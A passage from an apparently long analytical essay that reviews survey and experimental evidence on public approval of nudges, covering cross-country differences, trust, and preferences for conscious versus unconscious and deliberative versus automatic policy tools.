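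Approval also rose by 3 points with each additional step of concern about the environment, the same difference as for ten points more trust. It fell by 1 point with each additional step of belief that markets are the best way to solve environmental and economic problems. People's trust in each other was not clearly related to their overall approval, which fits the idea that trust in public institutions is what matters.

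But these results don't show that trust causes approval. The survey measured both at the same time, and people who are generally agreeable may both give high trust ratings and tick "approve". People may also trust institutions more because they like their policies. The trust score gives universities, the army and the United Nations the same weight as the government, so it doesn't measure trust in government alone. An experiment that varies who proposes a policy gives better evidence about cause.

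### Trust between countries

Even if trust makes individuals more approving of nudges, it might not explain why some countries are more approving than others, because people who trust their institutions equally give different answers in different countries. Approval was 14 points higher among South Koreans, and 7 points lower among Danes, than among Americans with the same trust score and other characteristics. The 21-point gap between otherwise similar South Koreans and Danes was slightly larger than the predicted gap between the least and most trusting people on the scale.

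Actual levels of trust in government make the differences in approval between countries harder to explain. According to figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, Danes have high confidence in their government, like other Scandinavians. Yet they approved of fewer nudges than people in the other five European countries. South Koreans had low confidence in the years before the survey and suspected their government of corruption as often as Hungarians did, but they approved of nearly every nudge. Hungary fits the explanation that low trust leads to low approval, since both were low there. Japan fits it only loosely, because confidence there was just slightly below the OECD average and had been rising since 2007.

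South Korea also provides a rough test over time. In the 2016 survey, approval of nudges was very high even though huge crowds were protesting against President Park Geun-hye, who was accused of corruption. By early 2018 the country had a new president, and approval had barely changed. If people judged these policies by their trust in the government of the day, approval should have changed more. The trust explanation could still be right, because people may despise a president and still trust the civil service that would run the policy. But in that case, ordinary figures on confidence in government can't settle the question.

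Sunstein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trust has "overriding importance" and advise governments to earn it. That advice is sensible for other reasons, and earning trust may help persuade doubtful citizens within a country, but trust is a weak explanation of why Danes and South Koreans disagree.

An older and much larger comparison also counts against the trust explanation. *Acceptable Behaviour?* (Branson, Duffy and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of about 18,500 adults in 24 countries, run by the polling company Ipsos in November 2010. Ipsos asked what governments should do about smoking, unhealthy food, retirement saving and environmental harm. Support for government action had little correlation with confidence in government, except in a few countries where confidence was very high, such as Saudi Arabia.

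### What else could explain the differences

In the Ipsos survey, a country's wealth predicted people's answers much better than trust did. The richer a country was per person, the less its people supported taxes and other restrictions on individuals. This correlation accounted for about 70 percent of the differences between countries. Another good predictor was the Power Distance Index, the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's measure of how far people in a society accept and expect unequal power. People in countries with high scores were more likely to support bans.

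Neither finding carries over easily to nudges, because most of the Ipsos questions were about stronger measures. Countries differed far more about those measures than about information:

| Measure (average of the four topics) | Average support | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 92% | 82% (US) | 98% (Indonesia) |
| Financial incentives | 87% | 73% (Sweden) | 95% (China) |
| Restrictions, including higher prices | 69% | 46% (US) | 88% (China) |
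| Outright bans or compulsion | 62% | 33% (US) | 87% (India and Saudi Arabia) |

Wealth is also a poor predictor of approval in the later nudge surveys. China and Mexico, which are poorer than Western Europe, are enthusiastic about nudges, but so is South Korea, which is rich. Hungary is poorer than Germany and less enthusiastic.

Japan is even harder to explain. In 2010, an average of 62 percent of Japanese respondents supported outright bans, the same as the overall figure and well above Britain's 49 percent, so the Japanese don't seem to dislike government intervention in general. Branson and colleagues found that Japanese respondents were tough on individuals but relatively lenient towards companies, and many of the fifteen nudges impose duties on restaurants, supermarkets, airlines or electricity providers. This could explain Japan's low approval, though South Koreans were also relatively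 lenient towards companies and later approved of nearly all the nudges.

Danish approval differs from the six-country European average mainly on seven of the fifteen policies, where it is more than 15 points lower. Six of the seven concern what people eat: calorie labels, traffic-light labels, the placement of healthy food, meat-free days, and the open and subliminal cinema messages, which are about both smoking and overeating. The seventh is the Red Cross donation. On the other eight policies, Danish approval is within 10 points of the average, and it is almost identical on the organ-donor question and the carbon charge.

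General distrust of government should lower approval of all nudges, so this pattern suggests a more specific objection. Danes may dislike the state steering adults' diets. Their views on salt warnings and sweet-free checkouts don't fit this explanation as well, because they were closer to the average on both. They were also closer to the average on the childhood obesity campaign, but that concerns children. Denmark's experience with a tax on saturated fat, introduced in 2011 and repealed about a year later, may also have mattered.

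In *Which Europeans like nudges?*, Loibl, Sunstein and colleagues reanalysed the 2015 data for Denmark, Hungary, the United Kingdom and Italy to see how well characteristics such as age, gender, income, education and region predicted the number of policies each person approved of. These characteristics explained only 4 to 6 percent of the variation in each country, and 2 to 3 percent after a correction for the large number of characteristics in the model.

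Richer people approved of more nudges in the United Kingdom and Italy but of fewer in Denmark. The researchers speculate that poorer, younger and less educated Danes trust their government and its welfare policies more, but the survey had no question about trust.

The researchers also measured how controversial each policy was by counting how many respondent characteristics had a statistically significant effect on approval. In Denmark, where there have been public arguments about pork in school and other public canteens, the most controversial policy by this count was the meat-free day. The method is less reliable for comparing countries because the British sample had 1,805 people, while the other three had between 741 and 852 each, and small differences are more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample. This alone could explain why the United Kingdom ranked as the most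 divided country. It may also explain why the most "controversial" British policy was a salt warning that 87 percent approved of.

### Whether the answers are sincere

High approval in China could reflect real enthusiasm. Air pollution was severe during the survey, with 23 cities issuing red alerts in December 2016, so people may have welcomed almost any policy on health or the environment. Nudges may also look harmless to people used to a government that relies on bans and once limited most families to one child.

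But respondents may have been hiding their real views. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for cases where people fear the consequences of honesty and publicly express opinions they don't hold. The researchers guaranteed anonymity, but a person answering online in China might not believe a foreign survey's promise, especially if she thinks the government keeps a score of good and bad citizens.

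Chinese respondents approved of the organ-donor item noticeably less than most others, which suggests that they weren't simply approving of everything. South Koreans also approved of it less, and they had much less reason to be afraid, since many of their fellow citizens were openly demanding that the president resign. This doesn't rule out preference falsification, because Chinese respondents might have felt freer to be honest about organ donation than about pollution or public health.

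Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of harmless policies, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many policies they approve of, so nobody has to reveal their view of the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who approve of it. Sunstein and colleagues asked about policies directly, so their survey can't show how much of the Chinese approval is real.

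The online samples are a problem in every country. In China, Russia, South Africa and South Korea, the researchers couldn't recruit enough people with little education, so they relaxed their targets and gave more weight to those they did find. The weighting barely changed the results. Approval of prominent healthy food in Japan rose from 42 to 47 percent, and no other figure moved by more than 3 points. But weighting can't account for the views of people who are never online, who may differ from people with the same schooling who join survey panels. More educated people were keener on information and less keen on subliminal advertising, so the researchers warn that they may have overestimated approval of information and underestimated approval of subliminal advertising.

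Even sincere answers can conflict. In the Ipsos survey, 69 percent of people supported a law requiring everyone to join a pension scheme, but 53 percent agreed that government should not get involved in what people save for retirement. More than a third agreed with both. Some of them may have understood "get involved" in a way that makes the two answers compatible, but others seem to dislike intervention in general while supporting it in specific cases. A questionnaire that covers only specific policies, like the fifteen nudges, would count these people as supporters.

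### The age of the evidence

The survey answers that can be compared directly between countries were collected from 2015 to early 2018. In Denmark, Germany and South Korea, approval was largely stable between the first survey and the repeat in 2018. But those surveys were only two or three years apart, and they preceded the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments intervened in daily life far more than any nudge does.

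More recent research covers different questions but suggests how trust might affect support for policies. Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) describes a survey of more than 6,000 people in four European countries. People who trusted politicians less were less willing to accept climate policies that cost them money, and were especially opposed to taxes. Malcolm Fairbrother, the sociologist who led the study, says people with low trust tend to overestimate what such policies will cost.

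If nudges worked the same way, trust should matter most for the ones that cost money. The five-country survey does not show this pattern. Trust was related to approval of defaults, which include the carbon charge and the Red Cross donation, about as strongly as to approval of free information campaigns. But the defaults also include policies with no stated price, so analyzing the two costly defaults separately would be a better test.

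It may also matter whom people trust. Sivonen, Härmä and Karvonen (2025) emphasise trust in science and traditional media in *Exploring climate nudge attitudes*, which uses a 2022 survey of 2,169 people in Finland. People who thought they knew a lot about climate change scored lower on both of the study's attitude measures if they had little trust in science. Finland is only one country, and the trust score in the five-country survey can't be used to test whether it matters whom people trust, because it combines trust in universities, politicians and the police into a single number.

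## Experiments that tell people a nudge works unconsciously

The country surveys can't show how many people object to unconscious influence in itself. Felsen and colleagues designed their 2013 experiment to test for this objection and predicted that people would prefer conscious influence.

### Job offers with a nudge attached

Each of the 2,775 respondents, who lived in the United States or Canada, imagined choosing between Company A and Company B. The offers were identical except that Company B had a programme to encourage some sensible behaviour. In the eating, exercising and investing scenarios, the companies were prospective employers. In the productivity scenario, they were offering a contract to a consultant whose pay depended on how productive she was, and in the purchasing scenario they were credit card companies. The table shows the covert and overt versions of each scenario.

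| Scenario | Covert version | Overt version | p-value, matching respondents | p-value, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | Unhealthy food is harder to reach | Labels show nutritional content | 0.006 | 0.38 |
| Purchasing | Unnecessary items are at the bottom of the page | A sidebar shows card balance and budget | below 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Exercising | The lift is slower than the stairs | Signs show the health benefits of stairs | 0.004 | 0.025 |
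| Investing | Beach icons show how much leisure savings would buy | A table shows how much money savings would produce | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Productivity | Non-work websites load slowly | An alert appears after a self-set time limit | 0.43 | 0.83 |

The covert programme was still attractive. In the eating scenario, the only one for which the paper prints averages, the overt cafeteria scored 6.81 and the covert one 6.33 on the nine-point scale, where anything above 5 means that the programme made people more likely to accept Company B's offer. *Public Acceptability in the UK and USA of Nudging to Reduce Obesity* (Petrescu, Hollands and colleagues, 2016), which used these figures to plan a follow-up, reports that people preferred the overt version in four of the five scenarios, by between 0.48 points (eating) and 1.08 points. The productivity scenario showed no reliable gap.

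The p-values in the table give the probability of a gap at least that large, in the predicted direction, if people liked both versions equally. The "matching" column leaves out people who disagreed with the description they had read, most of whom were in the covert groups. With everyone included, the preference for overt influence remained in purchasing, exercising and investing but disappeared in eating. Felsen and colleagues call the two sets of results similar, which is hard to accept for eating. There, a p-value of 0.38 with roughly 280 people in each group implies a gap of less than a tenth of a point.

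Dropping people may have created most of the gap in how much the two eating groups liked the programme. People who thought the programme worked more consciously also liked it more, with correlations of 0.21 in the covert group and 0.31 in the overt group. The people dropped from the covert group saw the programme as conscious, so they were probably keener on it than the rest, while those dropped from the overt group were probably less keen. Removing them therefore probably lowered the covert average and raised the overt one.

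Felsen and colleagues treat these correlations as further support for their prediction. Across both versions, the correlation was positive in all five scenarios, though in the productivity scenario it was only 0.08 and could be due to chance. Even the strongest, 0.28 in the investing scenario, accounts for just 8 percent of the variation in ratings. The direction of causation is also unclear. Someone who already wants to eat better may report that she would be choosing the salad consciously because she likes the programme, rather than liking the programme because the choice seems conscious.

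The researchers also asked whether choices made under the programme would reflect people's "authentic preferences". Authenticity was more closely related to favouring the programme, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.57. People who thought the programme worked consciously also expected their choices to be more authentic, but the correlations were weak (0.11 to 0.25). This fits the philosophers' concern about autonomy, since people seem to want their choices to remain their own. But many apparently thought a choice could be their own even if something had influenced it subconsciously.

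In every scenario, people who said they could use help with a behaviour liked both versions of the programme more. Wanting help changed how strongly people preferred one version over the other only in the eating scenario, where people who wanted less help leaned more towards the overt cafeteria. That result had a p-value of 0.039, and with five scenarios tested, at least one result like this would turn up by chance about a fifth of the time.

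The researchers suspected that the productivity scenario failed because people thought the company would benefit. They rewrote it to make clear that the consultant would earn more, but people still showed no preference. Another possible reason is that the overt tool was less pleasant, since an alert about wasted time may be more irritating than a slow web page.

Felsen and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which 155 new respondents directly compared a company with the covert cafeteria and a company with the overt one. The average rating was 5.52, about half a point from the midpoint, showing a mild but statistically reliable preference for the overt cafeteria.

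### The missing control group

Petrescu and colleagues noticed that this design can't show what people were reacting to. A gap between the two groups could mean that people dislike unconscious influence, that they like conscious influence, or both. To tell these apart, researchers need a third group that reads about the nudge but not about how it works.

If a neutral description of the eating programme had scored 6.8, the same as the overt one, the whole gap would come from people marking the covert programme down. If it had scored 6.3, the same as the covert one, people would have had no objection to subconscious influence and would just have given extra credit for conscious influence. A government planning an automatic nudge would face resistance in the first case, but would only miss some extra enthusiasm in the second.

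Petrescu and colleagues also noted that the two groups had read about different tools, and that interest in joining a company is only an indirect measure of approval. They added that the covert texts used the phrase "subconsciously-driven bias", and that respondents may have disliked these words more than the idea, since both "subconscious" and "bias" have negative connotations.

### The sugary drinks experiment

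Their own experiment kept the measures the same and changed only the explanation. The participants were 1,093 people in England, recruited by a market research company, and 1,082 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online work platform that Felsen and colleagues had used. They read about five government measures to reduce consumption of sugary drinks. Three were nudges: smaller portions, differently shaped containers, and a different place on the shelf. The other two were a tax and an education measure.

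The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group read that the measures worked through conscious processes. Another read that "people will not be conscious (i.e. not aware)" of how the measures affected their behaviour. The control group read nothing about the process. Everyone then rated each measure from −3 to +3 on how much they supported it, how acceptable they found it and how much they favoured introducing it. The researchers counted a measure as acceptable to a person if the average of that person's three ratings was above zero.

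The table gives the percentage who found each measure acceptable, with all three groups combined and the samples weighted to resemble the national populations.

| Measure | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Shelf location | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| Smaller portions | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| Container shape | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| Tax | 45.4 | 40.7 |

Mentioning unconscious processes didn't lower acceptance of any measure by a statistically significant amount in either country. In all six estimates for the three nudges (three in each country), people who read about unconscious processes were slightly *more* accepting than the control group. The largest increase was for shelf location in the UK, where the odds of acceptance were about 1.4 times those in the control group. By itself, this increase would pass the usual 5 percent test, but it didn't pass the stricter threshold the researchers used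 because they were making twenty comparisons. The four estimates for the tax and education were slightly negative.

Americans who read that the measures worked consciously did not differ significantly from the control group in their acceptance of any of the three nudges. They were a little less accepting of two and a little more accepting of the third.

This experiment was large enough to be informative. The researchers chose the sample size to give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about as large as the smallest one in the earlier study. A rough calculation from their estimates, using ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals, rules out a fall in acceptance of more than about five percentage points for any of the three nudges. With the stricter threshold, the limit is about nine points. The American respondents came from the same platform as the earlier sample, so the type of respondent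 is unlikely to explain why the results differ.

The experiment could still have missed a weaker objection, because someone whose support fell from +3 to +1 would count as finding the nudge acceptable. Petrescu and colleagues chose this yes-or-no measure because of how the answers were distributed, and acknowledge that it made their tests less sensitive.

People may also have disbelieved the explanation, as half of the covert group did in 2013. Petrescu and colleagues included two attention checks, but they don't describe asking people how they thought the measures worked. If half of their respondents also rejected the explanation, the measured effect would be about half the effect on those who believed it.

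The control group may also have guessed that shelf placement works unconsciously. If so, the extra sentence told people little they didn't already believe, and the experiment would show only that *mentioning* unconscious influence doesn't lower acceptance, not that people don't mind it. The group that read about conscious processes provides a partial check. If people were already holding unconscious influence against the nudges, being told that the nudges worked consciously should have raised acceptance, and it didn't. But people may not have believed what they were told, because it is hard to imagine how the shape of a bottle would make anyone deliberate.

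In both countries, perceived effectiveness was by far the strongest predictor of acceptance, and it mattered much more than what people read about the process. For each policy measure, people who rated its effectiveness one standard deviation higher had five to nine times the odds of accepting it. Some of this association may be rationalisation, since people who dislike a tax may also decide that it wouldn't work.

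### Threats to autonomy, and discouragement

People who defend autonomy worry about more than unconscious influence. In *How autonomy is understood in discussions on the ethics of nudging*, Vugts, van den Hoven and colleagues (2020) discuss several ways writers on nudging use the word. It can mean agency (roughly, the capacity to deliberate and decide), self-constitution (having an identity and goals of one's own) or freedom of choice (having options open). A nudge could threaten one of these without affecting the others.

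Vugts, van den Heuvel and Havermans (2024), in *Factors affecting public acceptance of healthy lifestyle nudges*, tested whether threats to autonomy reduce acceptance. They randomly assigned 318 people to judge one of eight ways to improve food choices in a supermarket. Six were nudges, each designed to affect one of the three aspects of autonomy, and two were small financial incentives. Some of the eight encouraged healthy choices and the others discouraged unhealthy ones.

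People found the financial incentives no less acceptable and no more patronising than the nudges, but they found it more acceptable, and less patronising, to encourage healthy choices than to discourage unhealthy ones. A second study with 314 people, set in a train station, produced the same pattern. Vugts and colleagues conclude that a threat to a specific aspect of autonomy doesn't necessarily affect acceptance.

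The conclusion is right to say only "not necessarily", because the experiment was much better able to detect an effect of direction than an effect of autonomy. With eight interventions and 318 people, about 40 people judged each intervention. If the researchers split the interventions evenly, they could compare about 160 people who read about encouragement with about 160 who read about discouragement, but only about 80 people judged the nudges aimed at any one aspect of autonomy. With groups of 80, they could reliably detect only a fairly large difference of more than 0.4 standard deviations, which is about twice the effect that Petrescu and colleagues designed their experiment to detect.

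The result about direction suggests another way to read the 2013 experiment. Four of its five covert programmes discouraged something (junk food, unnecessary purchases, the lift or non-work websites) by making it slower or harder to reach. None of the overt programmes added obstacles. So respondents who preferred the overt programmes may have objected to discouragement, or just to inconvenience, rather than to subconscious influence.

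This explanation fits eating, purchasing and exercising, but not the other two scenarios. The covert productivity software slowed people down, yet they liked it about as much as the overt version. In the investing scenario, neither version created an obstacle, but people clearly preferred the overt one.

### The mechanism and the tool

The investing scenario is therefore the best evidence in the 2013 experiment that people object to unconscious influence. Both versions give employees information about retirement at the moment of a pay rise, and people preferred the overt version even when the analysis included everyone. But a detailed table of money is also more useful than a row of beach icons for deciding how much to save, and employees may have found the icons childish. The subliminal advertising item in the European survey also suggests that people object to unconscious influence, but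 it is a more extreme case, because shoppers can see a smaller bottle even if they don't notice its effect on them.

The evidence that people object to particular tools is stronger. In the sugary drinks experiment, acceptance was 12 to 15 points higher for shelf location than for container shape, although both are automatic nudges and the same people read the same kind of explanation for each. Acceptance also differed widely among the three nudges in *Who accepts nudges*. Most people did not support the default, and only the rearrangement of products was acceptable by a considerable margin. Small changes to a single tool can also matter. When Lemken and colleagues altered the design of five default food nudges, acceptance of three of them rose, and full acceptance of the one that encouraged people to eat less meat rose by 24.5 percent. How much people felt a nudge intruded on their freedom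 of choice also influenced their answers.

Another set of experiments suggests that telling people about unawareness does affect a different judgement, which is how autonomous they expect to feel after someone has tried to steer their choice. *And How Would That Make You Feel* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2020) reports three online studies of this expectation. In the first, with 455 participants, people expected a default to violate their autonomy. In the second, with 601, they did not expect this of a social norm nudge, which tells people what others do. The third, with 750, left out the explanation that most people don't realise nudges are influencing their choices, and participants expected less harm to their autonomy.

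Wachner and colleagues conclude that people's negative expectations came mainly from this explanation. This need not conflict with the sugary drinks result, because expecting to feel less autonomous is different from disapproving. A person may think that a smaller bottle would influence her without her noticing, dislike that slightly, and still support the smaller bottle because she wants people to drink less sugar. The two experiments also covered different nudges, and a default may raise more concern about autonomy than a change in packaging.

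Researchers have shown that people sometimes prefer a tool that comes with a conscious explanation, and that telling people a nudge works without their awareness can make them expect to feel less autonomous. They haven't shown that unconscious influence by itself makes a visible nudge unacceptable to many people. The experiment that came closest to testing this directly found no loss of support, but its main weakness is that nobody knows how many respondents believed what they read.

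## How firm the preference for deliberative nudges is

People who don't mind a little unconscious influence may still prefer a nudge that prompts them to think. Jung and Mellers predicted that Americans would, and tested this on two online samples, of 250 and 800 people, which they matched to the US census on income, age and sex.

In the first study, everyone judged nine automatic nudges and four deliberative ones. On a simple average, 60 percent supported the deliberative nudges and 44 percent the automatic ones. The most popular nudge was a rule requiring retirement plans to tell customers their projected monthly income (83 percent support). The least popular was the narrowing road markings (20 percent).

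Support for the two groups overlaps a lot, though. Three automatic nudges had 58 percent support: putting salads first in school cafeterias, displaying healthy food prominently in grocery stores, and setting social networks to share posts only with friends unless users choose otherwise. Only 26 percent supported one of the deliberative nudges, a government website where people could track their energy use, bills and spending, and 51 percent opposed it. In their comments, people worried about privacy and said they didn't trust the government with the information.

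With so few items, the 16-point gap depends heavily on how the researchers sorted them. Jung and Mellers ran a factor analysis, which finds items that the same people tend to like. The results mostly matched their two categories, but the tracking website fitted better with the automatic nudges. Moving it there widens the gap to 29 points. It is also defensible to leave the website where it was and count the graphic cigarette warnings and the one-click donation request as deliberative, which shrinks the gap to 7 points.

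### The same aim with a default or with information

The second study gives a better comparison because it holds the aim constant. Jung and Mellers wrote five pairs of policies, in which one policy used a default and the other used information to encourage the same choice. All 800 participants rated all ten policies. The table gives the percentage who supported each version.

| Aim | Information | Default | Gap | Opposed the default |
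|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling in a medical plan | 88 | 57 | 31 | 33 |
| Enrolling in a retirement plan | 88 | 57 | 31 | 33 |
| Paying credit card bills in full | 82 | 41 | 41 | 47 |
| Becoming an organ donor | 82 | 39 | 43 | 51 |
| Reusing hotel towels | 82 | 61 | 21 | 28 |

On average, 84 percent supported the information and 51 percent supported the default. But a person can prefer information and still accept the default. Three of the five defaults won majority support, and many people must have supported both versions. For the retirement plan, 88 percent supported the information and 57 percent supported the default, so at least 45 percent supported both.

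Organ donation is the clearest case of people rejecting a default. In the first study, the default applied only to people "under hopeless medical conditions", yet 51 percent opposed it and 33 percent supported it. In the second, opposition was again 51 percent. Most people didn't object to the government promoting donation, since 82 percent supported giving licence applicants information about its benefits.

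Part of the gap between information and defaults arises because the credit card default could take a large sum from someone's bank account and the donor default concerns people's bodies. Reisch and Sunstein's rule about explicit consent covers money and, they believe, body parts, so it would predict objections to both. Without these two pairs, the average gap falls from 33 points to 28, so most of the preference for information has some other explanation.

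People may prefer information to defaults because it has less effect. An employee who does nothing after getting a leaflet about a pension plan stays out of the plan, but would end up in it if enrollment were the default. Someone could prefer the leaflet for that reason without having a view about automatic and deliberative thinking.

In both versions of the hotel pair, the hotel doesn't wash towels that guests leave on the rack, so a guest who does nothing gets the same result. One version adds an explanation, and the government requires the hotel to provide that information instead of requiring the towel policy. This pair had the smallest gap of the five, 21 points. It is only one pair, and few people feel strongly about towels, but it suggests that the other gaps partly reflect what happens to people who do nothing.

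People preferred information to defaults however the nudges were worded. Across four descriptions, which stressed either benefits or costs, to either "you" or society, average support on the scale from −3 to +3 ranged from 0.10 to 0.29 for the defaults and from 1.61 to 1.74 for the information. People also liked companies 0.61 points more, on a similar scale, when they used the deliberative nudges. In all four descriptions, people were not told whether the default or the information would change behaviour more.

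### What people thought the nudges would do

In both studies, people also rated how they saw each nudge, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("extremely"). These are the averages:

| Perception | Study 1, automatic | Study 1, deliberative | Study 2, automatic | Study 2, deliberative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens autonomy | 3.40 | 3.28 | 3.36 | 1.94 |
| Paternalistic | 4.52 | 4.37 | 3.68 | 2.91 |
| Effective for making better decisions | 3.18 | 3.44 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
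| Necessary for changing behaviour | 3.26 | 3.57 | 2.71 | 4.05 |
| Right goal to have | 3.86 | 4.16 | 2.90 | 3.92 |
| Sends the right message about people's ability to decide | 3.43 | 3.57 | 2.51 | 4.06 |

As Jung and Mellers expected, people saw automatic nudges as more threatening and more paternalistic than deliberative ones. Contrary to their expectations, people also saw automatic nudges as less effective and less necessary. All these differences were small in the first study, at most about a third of a point, but much larger in the second, where people judged the matched pairs.

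Jung and Mellers call the result about effectiveness ironic, because automatic nudges such as smaller meal portions tend to work better than deliberative ones such as calorie labels. But their respondents weren't necessarily wrong, because the question asked about making better decisions, not about changing behaviour. A default that enrols employees who never read about the pension changes what happens to them without improving anyone's decision. Respondents could know that and still rate information as more effective. The ratings of what was "necessary for changing behaviour" are harder to defend, and there the gap in the second study was even larger.

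The researchers ran a mediation analysis on the second study to estimate how much of the gap in support these perceptions might account for. For each perception, they multiplied the effect of nudge type on that perception by the strength of the perception's association with support. Information lowered the perceived threat to autonomy by 1.40 points, and each point of threat was associated with 0.26 points less support, so threat accounts for about 0.36 points, or a quarter, of the total gap of roughly 1.5. Perceived effectiveness accounts for just under a fifth (0.27 points) and perceived necessity for nearly half (0.67 points). The three shares can't be added together because the researchers analysed each perception separately, so the shares overlap.

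The analysis suggests that beliefs about what is needed matter more than fears about autonomy, but the goal ratings cast some doubt on this. The two policies in each pair had the same goal, yet people rated the goal of the deliberative version about a point higher. They may have understood "goal" loosely, or liking a policy may have led them to rate everything about it higher. If liking raised the goal rating, it probably also raised the ratings of effectiveness and necessity. Part of the apparent effect of beliefs on support would then be an effect of support on beliefs.

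Personality data also provide weak evidence that a concern with autonomy is behind the preference. People with a strong desire for control, who said, for example, that they try to avoid being told what to do, were less supportive of automatic nudges in both studies (correlations of −0.20 and −0.11). Their support for deliberative nudges was hardly different from anyone else's (−0.07 and −0.02). We would expect this pattern if people prefer deliberative nudges because they want to stay in charge, but the correlations are small. Even the largest accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in support for automatic nudges.

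Jung and Mellers report the same pattern for "reactant" people, who tend to resist anyone who tries to influence them, but their figures don't show it clearly. In the first study, reactance had almost no relationship with support for either kind of nudge. In the second, the correlation was −0.18 for automatic nudges and −0.15 for deliberative ones, and in a sample of 800 even the weaker correlation would normally count as statistically significant. Individualists, who think people should look after their own welfare without government interference, had the strongest objections, and they opposed both kinds of nudge. In the first study, the two correlations were almost equal, at −0.38 and −0.35. Much of their opposition seems to be to the government's involvement, whatever method it uses.

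### When the automatic nudge works better

In a nationally representative American survey, Sunstein asked people to choose between automatic and deliberative nudges with the same aim. In important contexts, most respondents preferred the deliberative nudge. But when he told them to assume that the automatic nudge was "significantly more effective", many of them switched to it.

Three people might choose financial education over automatic enrolment in a pension for different reasons. The first believes that education gets more people to save. The second believes that both work about equally well and wants employees to decide for themselves. The third would choose education even if it did almost nothing. If all three are told that enrolment works much better, the first will switch and the third won't. The second could go either way, depending on whether they think the extra saving justifies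 a less considered choice.

Sunstein's result therefore shows that many people aren't like the third person. It can't show how many are like the first rather than the second, since both may switch. The clearest way to separate them is to tell respondents that the two nudges are equally effective, which removes the first person's reason for preferring education but not the second's.

If Sunstein's respondents resembled those of Jung and Mellers, many believed at first that deliberative nudges were more effective, and his instruction asked them to assume the opposite and to treat the difference as large. Some may not have accepted this. A respondent who has seen colleagues ignore their pension statements can easily assume that automatic enrolment works better, but one who doubts that pictures on cigarette packets have any effect may keep her original answer because she doesn't accept the assumption.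 So the people who stayed with the deliberative nudge aren't all defending a principle.

The instruction could also have backfired. Jung and Mellers note that an automatic nudge might seem more threatening once people understand how well it works. The more people a default influences, the more power it gives whoever sets it. Some respondents may have felt more threatened, but overall, opinion moved towards the automatic nudge.

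Republicans, Democrats and independents gave surprisingly similar answers in a range of contexts. If the preference for deliberative nudges came mainly from a belief in small government, Republicans should have held it more strongly. The similarity makes a partisan explanation unlikely, but it is consistent with both a shared respect for agency and a shared belief about which nudges work.

### Judging two policies together or one at a time

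Sunstein's respondents had to compare two policies, and the comparison itself may create some of the preference. Davidai and Shafir (2018), in *Are ‘nudges’ getting a fair shot?*, tested this by varying whether people judged the policies in joint evaluation, side by side, or in separate evaluation, each on its own. (They use "nudge" only for the automatic kind, and call information and education campaigns "traditional" policies.)

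People strongly preferred the traditional policies when they evaluated them side by side with automatic nudges, but this preference was significantly weaker when they evaluated each policy separately. They were then more likely to endorse an automatic nudge and saw it as less paternalistic. When Davidai and Shafir told people how effective the policies were relative to each other, people were willing to endorse automatic nudges even in side-by-side comparisons.

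Psychologists have found many such differences between joint and separate evaluation. The best-known explanation, Christopher Hsee's "evaluability hypothesis", is that some features are hard to judge without something to compare them with. Someone who reads only about automatic pension enrolment will probably think about whether employees save enough. The lack of deliberation may not occur to her, and if it does, she has no standard for deciding whether it is a serious fault. If she also reads about an education campaign with the same aim, the aim no longer distinguishes the two policies, and the most noticeable difference is that only the campaign encourages employees to think.

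This is a reason to be careful with the 33-point gap in the second study by Jung and Mellers. Each person rated each policy separately, but everyone saw both members of all five pairs and could easily have compared them. The gap would probably have been smaller if each person had seen only one version. The experiments that described nudges as conscious or unconscious to separate groups found small differences or none, though they asked different questions about different tools. Direct comparison doesn't always produce a strong preference either. When Felsen and colleagues asked people to compare the two cafeteria programmes, the preference for the overt one was mild.

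### Which judgement should count

Most people encounter nudges one at a time. A new employee learns that her company has enrolled her in a pension, and a hotel guest finds a card about reusing towels. Neither sees the alternative that the company or hotel could have chosen. Separate evaluation, in which people judge a nudge without comparing it to another, therefore deserves more weight when predicting whether people will complain about an existing nudge.

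By contrast, an official deciding how to increase pension saving should compare the alternatives, as should a legislator or a voter in a referendum. Citizens may also start comparing them once a policy becomes controversial, because an opponent of automatic enrolment is likely to say that the government could have educated people instead. Support that looked strong when people evaluated the policy on its own could then fall.

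Joint evaluation lets people notice a less intrusive way to reach the same goal. That matters morally, since a person who accepts a default only because nobody mentioned an information campaign hasn't really endorsed the default over the campaign. But a comparison can mislead if it reveals one difference and hides another. Two short descriptions make it obvious that one policy bypasses deliberation, but respondents won't know how many more people would save, donate or eat better unless somebody tells them.

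So a joint comparison without information about effectiveness is a poor guide to what people would choose if they knew the facts. When that information is included, a joint comparison deserves the most weight for choosing between policies, because it shows people both the method and the result. Davidai and Shafir found that people who compared nudges this way were willing to endorse the automatic ones. But the information has to be accurate, and if a particular default doesn't work better, telling people that automatic nudges generally do would mislead them about it.

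### The less popular nudges that work better

In Cadario and Chandon's survey of healthy-eating nudges, approval ranged from 43 to 85 percent, and the more effective nudges were less popular. All the nudges had the same broad aim, so the 42-point range must come from something else about them. A government that chose the most popular nudge would tend to choose one that did little to change what people eat.

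People may dislike the effective nudges for reasons other than their effectiveness. Smaller portions, the most effective and least popular intervention, give customers less food, which labels don't, and some people may suspect that the price will stay the same. The comparison covers only a few kinds of nudge, so one or two unpopular features of the effective ones could explain the whole pattern.

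People approve more of nudges they believe to be effective, but the studies of healthy eating and sugary drinks couldn't show whether the approval or the belief came first. Sunstein, and separately Davidai and Shafir, gave participants information about effectiveness, and support for automatic nudges rose. Beliefs about effectiveness therefore seem to influence approval, though people may also convince themselves that the policies they like will work.

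Besides effectiveness, details of a nudge's design that a comparison of broad categories would miss can affect how much people support it. When Lemken and colleagues redesigned German food defaults, some gained support while remaining defaults.

### Respect for agency or a mistaken belief

People may prefer deliberative nudges on principle, because they value agency. They would then favour policies that inform people because they want to make their own decisions and want others to do the same. Alternatively, they may overestimate how much information changes behaviour, and prefer deliberative nudges only because they expect them to be more effective.

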